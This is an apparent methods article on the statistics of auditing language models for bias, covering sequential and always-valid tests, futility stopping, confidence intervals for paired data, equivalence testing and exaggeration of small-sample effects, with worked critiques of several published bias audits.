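If an auditor tests for bias repeatedly as data come in and stops at the first significant result, the overall false positive rate can exceed 5% even though the rate for each check does not. In large samples, five equally spaced checks at the 0.05 level give an overall rate of 14%, and 20 checks give 25%. An auditor who kept collecting data and checking indefinitely would eventually find a significant bias in any model, including an unbiased one.

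### Limits for planned checks

Group-sequential designs allow a fixed number of checks, with stricter limits that keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Clinical researchers developed these designs so that a trial could end early if a treatment clearly worked. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming introduced the limits that are now widely adopted in 1979. Their limits are very strict at first and loosen as data accumulate. The main alternative, the Pocock design, uses the same limit throughout.

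The table compares five equally spaced checks under each design with a single test at the end, for a power of 0.80.

| Design | Limits on the p-value | Maximum sample relative to a single test |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023, 0.041 | 1.03 |
| Pocock | 0.016 at every check | 1.23 |

An audit that needs 312 pairs with a single test needs at most about 321 with O'Brien–Fleming limits and 384 with Pocock limits. If the bias is as large as assumed in planning, either design uses about a fifth fewer pairs on average than a single test, because it often stops early. O'Brien–Fleming limits seem the better default for an audit, since they add only about 9 pairs when it doesn't stop early.

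Gordon Lan and David DeMets made the schedule flexible in 1983 with the alpha-spending function. It sets how much of the allowed error the auditor may have used once a share t of the planned sample is in. A common version is

A(t) = 2 × (1 − Φ(z_(α/2)/√t))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For α = 0.05, A(t) is 0.002 at 40% of the sample, 0.011 at 60%, 0.028 at 80% and 0.05 at the end. These are running totals. To get the limit for a particular check, the auditor has to account for the error already spent at earlier ones.

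### Stopping when success is unlikely

An auditor can also stop because a significant result has become unlikely, which is called stopping for futility. Auditors usually judge this by conditional power, the probability, given the data so far, that the finished test will be significant. Stopping for futility can't create a false positive, so it doesn't require a stricter significance threshold, but it can end a test that would have found a real bias.

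Conditional power depends on what the auditor assumes about the remaining data. Suppose the plan is 35 informative answers, of which at least 24 must go the same way, and the first 20 split 11 to 9 against A. The test can then realistically succeed only if at least 13 of the last 15 also go against A. The chance of that is 1% if the true split is the observed 55:45, and 24% if it is the planned 75:25. Assuming the observed split saves more rollouts but discards more real biases that had an unlucky start.

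### Tests that allow a check at any time

Always-valid tests let the auditor check after every pair and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* gives one for discordant pairs. If b pairs went against A and c against B, the test calculates

e = average over θ of (2θ)ᵇ × (2(1 − θ))ᶜ

where θ takes values from 0.01 to 0.99, excluding 0.5. Each term is the likelihood of the data if a share θ of discordant pairs went against A, divided by their likelihood under no bias. If the model is unbiased, the chance that e ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, so the auditor can report a bias as soon as it does.

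This freedom requires stronger evidence. With 40 discordant pairs, a split of 27 to 13 is significant under the ordinary exact test. The always-valid test needs 30 to 10, which gives an e of about 32, while 29 to 11 gives only about 12. In the paper's simulations, the always-valid test stopped on average after 1.84 to 2.32 times the sample that a single planned test would need. It has no maximum sample size, but for a benchmark of 12,032 questions the paper gives a required sample 2.15 times the usual one. A few scheduled checks therefore need a much smaller sample, and always-valid tests make most sense for audits with no planned end.

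The paper also says that one pair of models, with discordant counts of 1,680 and 1,454, fails the always-valid test, but its own formula gives an e of nearly 80, well above the threshold of 20. The pair fails to meet only the paper's stricter standard for a resolved comparison.

### Biases in the Blind Spot

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin et al., ICML 2026) combined several of these methods to search for "unverbalized" biases, attributes that change a model's decision but that its written reasoning doesn't cite as a justification. OpenAI's o3 model read 30 applications for each of the three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions) and suggested attributes that might matter, such as gender, religion or formal writing. It didn't see the tested models' decisions, so those decisions couldn't influence which attributes it suggested.

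After quality checks, 321 concepts remained across the three tasks. For each concept, another model wrote two versions of every application, for example one from a man and one from a woman, and each of the seven tested models decided on both. A McNemar test with a Bonferroni correction then compared the decisions.

The researchers started with about 200 pairs per concept and roughly doubled the total at each stage, ending with between 766 and 2,500. After each stage, they dropped concepts that a model had cited as a reason in more than 30% of its discordant pairs. They also stopped a test early if its p-value was below an O'Brien–Fleming limit, or if its conditional power fell below 1% after at least 25 discordant pairs.

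The pipeline tested 1,194 combinations of concept and model. Of these, 767 dropped out at the first stage because the model had cited the concept, and 323 stopped for futility. The study reported 52 biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and a median of 3.1. Fewer than 52 of these are distinct, because the study counts different ways of signaling the same attribute separately. Hiring alone has six versions of gender. Every gender bias favored women, and every racial or ethnic bias favored minority applicants.

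Its table of minimum detectable effects, partly reproduced here, shows the cost of the correction when 20% of pairs are discordant.

| Pairs | Detectable difference at 0.05 | Detectable difference at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.2 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

Most of the reported biases are smaller than 4.6 points, but they were still detectable because the actual discordance rates ranged from 5% to 20%. At 5%, the smallest bias detectable with 1,600 pairs at a significance level of 0.001 falls to about 2.3 points. The smallest reported effect, 1.5 points for GPT-4.1 on loans, could meet the corrected significance threshold only if no more than about 5% of its pairs were discordant.

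The researchers estimate that early stopping reduced the number of pairs per concept by about 40% and the total cost by about a third, from roughly $7,500 to $5,000, or $97 per reported bias. They attribute the savings to the two statistical stopping rules. However, the audit dropped most concepts after the first stage because the model had cited them, so it is unclear how much early stopping would save without that filter.

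The futility rule can also discard a real bias after a weak start, because it assumes that the current trend will continue. For a true 3-point bias on loans with a discordance rate of 10%, testing all 2,500 pairs would detect the bias about 90% of the time, but the rule has about a 7% chance of dropping it after only 400 pairs. Rerunning the loan audit of one model with five random seeds found a gender bias every time, but a bias for minority ethnicity only twice.

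### Why 17 intervals include zero

Only 35 of the 52 reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This looks like a serious problem, because each bias had to pass a significance threshold far stricter than 0.05, and intervals that matched the test would have excluded zero in all 52 cases.

The mismatch arises because the intervals don't account for pairing. The study used the method from *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions* (Agresti and Caffo, 2000), which adds one success and one failure to each sample. This method treats the two samples as independent, so it loses the precision gained from pairing.

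Readers can estimate the correct intervals from the printed p-values, since dividing an effect by the z-value for its p-value gives the standard error.

| Reported bias | Pairs | Printed interval (points) | Interval implied by the p-value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, Spanish skills, hiring | 1,175 | 0.3 to 7.7 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, minority ethnicity, loans | 1,490 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 4.4 to 7.6 |
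| Gemma 3 27B, formal tone, loans | 1,490 | 1.4 to 7.3 | 2.9 to 5.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, English proficiency, loans | 2,191 | 1.1 to 6.0 | 2.2 to 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, female applicants, admissions | 1,290 | 1.0 to 7.6 | 2.1 to 6.5 |

The printed intervals are 1.5 to 2.4 times too wide. In the first row, QwQ's effect and p-value imply about 89 discordant pairs, split 68 to 21. The matched-pairs formula in MRC CBU's *R code for running Agresti-Min CI for difference in paired proportions*, which adds half a count to each of the four possible outcomes of a pair, also gives the narrower interval of 2.4 to 5.6 points. The 17 printed intervals that include zero are therefore no reason to doubt the biases they describe.

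### Stage limits and the number of families

The stage limits contain an error, at least as the paper describes them. The paper compares the p-value at each stage with A(t), the running total of allowed error, as if that were the limit for a single check. At the last stage A(t) equals the whole corrected level, so false positives from earlier stages push the overall rate above that level. With five equally spaced checks and a level of 0.05, the true false positive rate would be about 6%. The excess is smaller at the study's stricter levels. With 80 concepts, the corrected level for each is 0.000625, and the true rate would be about 0.0007.

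The Bonferroni correction applies separately to each model and task, not across the whole study, which makes 21 families of tests with a 5% error rate each. If no model had any bias and the families were independent, the study would have a 66% chance of reporting at least one bias. But the expected number of false findings is about one, or slightly more with the lenient stage limits, so nearly all of the 52 results should reflect real effects of the edits.

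A follow-up test of 281 concepts on Gemma-2-9B warrants more caution. The paper reports a significant effect of the loan-to-income ratio, with a p-value of 0.001. But its corrected significance threshold was 0.05/281, or 0.000178, so the test found no significant effect by the paper's own standard.

### Early stopping exaggerates effects

The researchers say that their effect sizes "should be read as lower bounds" because strict significance thresholds suppress borderline detections. Such thresholds do hide weak biases, but they also inflate the estimated size of the biases that pass, as small samples do. Suppose a true bias is 2 points, 10% of 2,500 pairs are discordant, and the corrected significance level is 0.0006. The test is then significant only if the observed difference is at least 2.2 points. This happens in about 39% of audits, and the average estimate in those audits is 2.6 points.

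Early stopping adds to the exaggeration because a test is most likely to stop when chance has made the difference look large. *Early Stopping Bias*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, describes the same distortion in clinical trials that end early because a treatment seems to work. About two thirds of the biases in the study's main tables came from tests that stopped early. An auditor would have to measure those biases again on new applications, with a sample size fixed in advance, to find out how large they really are.

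## What a result of no detected bias shows

When an audit finds no significant bias, the model may be balanced, or the audit may have had too little data to detect a bias. Suppose the auditor sends the 400 matched pairs to a second model, which refuses less often than the first. It refuses only A's request in 9 pairs, only B's in 7 and both in 4. The discordance rate is 4%, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.80, and the refusal rates are 3.25% for A and 2.75% for B.

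The auditor can report that the test found no bias, but not that the model treats both sides alike. The difference of half a point has a standard error of 1 point, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 2.5 points. At the upper end, the model would refuse A's requests nearly twice as often as B's. The Wilson interval for A's share of the discordant pairs runs from 33% to 77%, which includes the 75:25 split the auditor found in the original model.

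### Why observed power adds nothing

Researchers with a non-significant result sometimes calculate the test's power afterwards, as if the effect they observed were the true one. They then argue that if this "observed power" is high, the test would have found a real effect. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that the argument can't work, because the p-value alone determines observed power. For a two-sided test with a test statistic of z,

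Observed power = Φ(|z| − 1.96) + Φ(−|z| − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| p-value | z | Observed power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 1.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 2.81 | 0.80 |

A non-significant result from this test can't have an observed power much above 0.50, so the combination that the argument needs, a non-significant result with high observed power, never occurs. Observed power is also higher for a p-value of 0.10 than for one of 0.80, so the argument would treat the p-value of 0.10 as better evidence of no bias, although it is the stronger sign of a bias. Even *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016), a blog post that defends some power calculations based on observed effects, agrees that such calculations are often uninformative for a single test.

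A minimum detectable effect can be similarly misleading if the researcher calculates it from the finished data and treats it as an upper limit on the true effect. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.03 just misses significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result does not rule out a true value of 4, even though the test had a power of 0.97 against that value.

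The auditor should state the minimum detectable effect before the audit and the confidence interval after it. With 400 pairs and an expected discordance rate of 4%, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 points, or an 85:15 split among the discordant pairs, so the design could reliably detect only an extreme lean. The confidence interval shows which biases the results rule out, in this case anything beyond 2.5 points against A or 1.5 points against B.

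### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the bias is at least as large as some margin, Δ, in one direction or the other. To reject it, the auditor runs two one-sided tests, each at a significance level of 0.05, and both must succeed:

(D + Δ)/SE > 1.645 and (Δ − D)/SE > 1.645

where D is the observed difference (A's refusal rate minus B's) and SE is its standard error. The test on the left rules out a bias of Δ or more against B, and the one on the right rules out a bias of Δ or more against A. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ, a result that Hoenig and Heisey credit to Schuirmann (1987). The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

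The second model's 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1 points. The auditor can therefore claim equivalence within 3 points but not within 2.

A bias can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. If the auditor sent 40,000 pairs at the same discordance rate and observed a difference of 0.25 points, the standard error would be 0.1 points. The bias would be significant (z = 2.5), but the 90% interval would run from 0.09 to 0.41 points, well inside a one-point margin. This model would fail the older rule, which declares "no effect" when a powerful test is not significant. That rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the audit grows, because smaller differences become significant. Hoenig and Heisey point out that more precise data should make equivalence easier to establish.

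### How many pairs equivalence takes

If the true difference is zero, the observed one falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For the 90% interval to fit inside the margin in those cases, the margin has to be at least 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors wide on each side. The standard error is √(d/N), which gives

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d/Δ² ≈ 8.6 × d/Δ²

At a discordance rate of 4% and a margin of one point, the auditor needs about 3,400 pairs to show equivalence. Detecting a one-point bias takes about 3,140, so an audit large enough to detect that bias is nearly large enough to show equivalence. The second model's 400 pairs could not have shown equivalence within one point, because even with an observed difference of zero, the interval would have extended 1.6 points each way. No result could pass with fewer than about 1,080 pairs.

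A small true bias makes equivalence much harder to show, because the interval is no longer centered in the margin.

| Discordance rate | Pairs to detect a 1-point bias | Pairs to show equivalence within 1 point, no bias | The same, with a true bias of half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,570 | 1,710 | 4,950 |
| 4% | 3,140 | 3,430 | 9,890 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 8,570 | 24,730 |

Few models will have a bias of exactly zero, so the last column is probably the safer guide for planning.

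### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest bias that would matter, and the auditor has to set it before seeing the results. Otherwise, an auditor who sees an interval ending at 2.1 points can easily decide that a bias of 2.2 points is negligible.

For a rare response, an equivalence margin in percentage points may not test for bias. If a model refuses at most 1% of requests about either side, the gap can't exceed one point, so the model is "equivalent" within one point even if it refuses only requests about A. Setting the margin on how discordant pairs split between the two sides avoids this problem. If the true split is even, an audit needs about 214 discordant pairs to show that it lies between 60:40 and 40:60, which means roughly 5,350 pairs in total if 4% are discordant.

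### An audit of pain management

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether models undertreat minority patients' pain, as human clinicians do. They gave models medical cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which they stated or implied with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on an opioid. Young and Matthews compared the results for each of seven identities with those for a White man with the same case.

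Study 1 tested four open-weight models on six cases. Study 2 tested 24 configurations of 17 models, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two configurations. It repeated the six cases on all 24 configurations and tested 17 of the configurations on 50 more cases written by a clinician. None of Study 2's 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the whole study.

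That count is limited evidence against bias, because 672 of the comparisons come from the six cases. Young and Matthews made the case the unit of analysis, and with six cases the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. They note that none of these comparisons could pass the Holm correction over seven identities, which requires the smallest p-value to be no more than about 0.007. For any of them to pass the study-wide correction, at least 867 comparisons would have needed p-values of 0.031 or lower. In practice, a bias could have been detected only in the 714 comparisons on the clinician's cases.

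The equivalence tests are more informative. All 574 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within one point. The researchers acknowledge that this margin is generous. It is half the two-point change that patients with chronic pain consider important, but in Study 1 it was about one standard deviation of a model's ratings. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave each of the six cases the same rating every time, so its ratings could not reveal a bias. But on the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences were also equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point, which is strong evidence against any sizable bias in these ratings.

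The opioid decisions are much less certain:

| Cases and outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Study 1, strong opioid | Intervals reach −25 and +20 points |
| Study 2, clinician's cases, opioid offered | 229 of 238 differences equivalent within 10 points, 170 within 5 |
| Study 2, clinician's cases, high dose | 222 of 238 differences equivalent within 10 points, 118 within 5 |

Young and Matthews call the opioid result in Study 1 an absence of evidence. They chose the sample size for feasibility and calculated the minimum detectable effects afterwards, which were 4 to 14 points for the opioid decision. These figures suggest more precision than the intervals do because they were calculated as if the 30 or 60 pairs in each comparison were independent, although all the pairs come from six cases.

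Another weakness of estimating detectable effects from the results is that some of them came out as exactly zero. On the clinician's cases with race and sex stated, Gemma 3 12B never changed its decision to offer an opioid, so the formula implies that the study could detect any bias, however small. By the rule of three, identity could still affect the decision in up to about 6% of similar cases.

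The noise floors also provide little evidence against bias. In Study 1, repeating the identical prompt changed the opioid decision in 1.7% to 17.9% of pairs, depending on the model and the type of cue. In Study 2, changing the identity altered answers more often than repeating the prompt did, by a median of only 0.5 percentage points. But for a yes-or-no decision, this excess is the square of the change in the probability of a yes, so a 7-point change in that probability in every case would produce an excess of only about 0.5 points.

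Six comparisons remained significant after Holm correction within a model, and all favored Black patients. The largest opioid difference was for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning, which offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men (95% interval 4.0 to 17.7). The six results come from 5 of the 102 families of tests on the clinician's cases, about the number expected by chance at a 5% error rate per family. Their shared direction is suggestive of a real difference, but the comparisons are not independent because they use the same reference responses. DeepSeek's result is worth retesting on new cases.

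### Biases that cancel

An average difference near zero can also hide real biases in opposite directions. Suppose a model's discordant pairs split 30 to 10 against A on medical requests and 30 to 10 in its favor on legal ones. The total is 40 to 40, with a p-value of 1, although each topic alone has a p-value of 0.002. Collecting more pairs would only strengthen the evidence that the average is near zero. The auditor can find these biases by testing each topic separately and correcting for the number of topics.

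PowerBench's language results show the same thing across models. Martorell and colleagues sent every request in eight languages and compared refusal rates for 22 models, leaving out two that produced unusable responses in Swahili. Averaged over models, the eight languages differed by at most 5 percentage points for any type of request. Individual models differed far more:

| Model | Least refused language | Most refused language | Range (points) | Range expected by chance |
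|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | French, 6.1% | Swahili, 26.0% | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | English, 11.8% | French, 27.6% | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | Chinese, 19.3% | English, 35.1% | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | Swahili, 19.6% | Chinese, 35.1% | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Chinese, 2.6% | French, 3.5% | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The figures cover the 576 power-shifting requests. Grok refused most often in English, while DeepSeek refused least often in English, and any two models' rankings of the languages by refusal rate barely agreed. The differences between languages within models were not just noise, because each model tended to refuse more often in the same languages across different types of request, and the range across languages exceeded chance for 20 of the 22 models.

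Even an unbiased model's refusal rates will vary somewhat between languages, so the observed range has to be compared with the range expected by chance. To estimate the chance range, Martorell and colleagues randomly reassigned each model's eight verdicts on a request among the languages and recalculated the range. They repeated this thousands of times. Shuffling preserves how often the model refuses each request but removes any connection with language. Gemma's range of 0.9 points is smaller than the 1.5 points expected by chance, so it is no evidence of a language bias.

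The same problem affects the absolute value of the index of direction, |b − c|/(b + c). With four changed verdicts and no bias, the split is 2 to 2 in 6 of 16 sequences (an index of 0), 3 to 1 either way in 8 (0.5) and 4 to 0 either way in 2 (1). The average is

(6 × 0 + 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/16 = 0.375

The absolute value expected by chance is about 0.8/√m for m changed verdicts, which is 0.25 for 10 changed verdicts and 0.08 for 100. An auditor who ranked models by the raw absolute value would tend to put the models with the fewest changed verdicts at the top.

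Signed and absolute measures of bias can disagree. In PowerBench's direct comparison of the US with China, the absolute bias exceeded chance for disempowerment and power-grabbing requests, but the signed bias was not significant for either. Individual models were biased, but in no clear shared direction. When the comparison used allies of the two countries, the signed bias was significant for disempowerment but the absolute bias was not. This can happen when models share a bias too weak to detect in each model alone.

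### When a small audit does find a bias

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two ways a significant estimate can be wrong. It can have the wrong sign, or it can exaggerate the size of the effect. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. At a power of 0.80, this ratio is only 1.12 and sign errors almost never happen. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 0.5, and sign errors when it is below about 0.1.

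Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl. The standard error was 3.3 points, and other research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even with a true difference of 1 point, the study's power would have been 6%. A significant result would have had the wrong sign 19% of the time, and would have exaggerated the difference about eightfold.

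The binomial distribution gives the corresponding figures for an audit that uses the exact test.

| True split | Discordant pairs | Power | Average split when significant | Exaggeration of the lean | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 12 | 0.05 | 85:15 | 7.0 | 16% |
| 60:40 | 12 | 0.09 | 85:15 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 60:40 | 40 | 0.21 | 71:29 | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| 60:40 | 199 | 0.80 | 61:39 | 1.1 | practically 0% |

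(The average split ignores direction, and the lean is its distance from 50:50.)

With 12 discordant pairs, only a split of at least 10 to 2 is significant, so every reported bias looks extreme. If the true split is 55 to 45, about one in six significant results would also show a bias in the wrong direction.

Unlike observed power, this calculation can be useful after an audit, because the assumed effect comes from outside the data. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing that effect on earlier research. If there is no earlier research, an auditor can try several plausible splits, as in the table.

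Statisticians disagree about how useful these error rates are. According to the 2025 blog post *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, Gelman now sees their value as mainly rhetorical and says he would not use the method himself. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique in a psychology methods journal, recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero, and reporting either a bias-adjusted effect or the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could have been significant.

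An audit can easily report its critical effect size. For 12 discordant pairs, it is a 10-to-2 split. For DeepSeek's opioid offers, the standard error was roughly 3 points, so only an observed difference of about 8 points or more could have passed the strictest Holm limit. The observed difference was 10.3 points, which is close enough to that limit to suggest that the true difference, if there is one, is smaller than 10.3.
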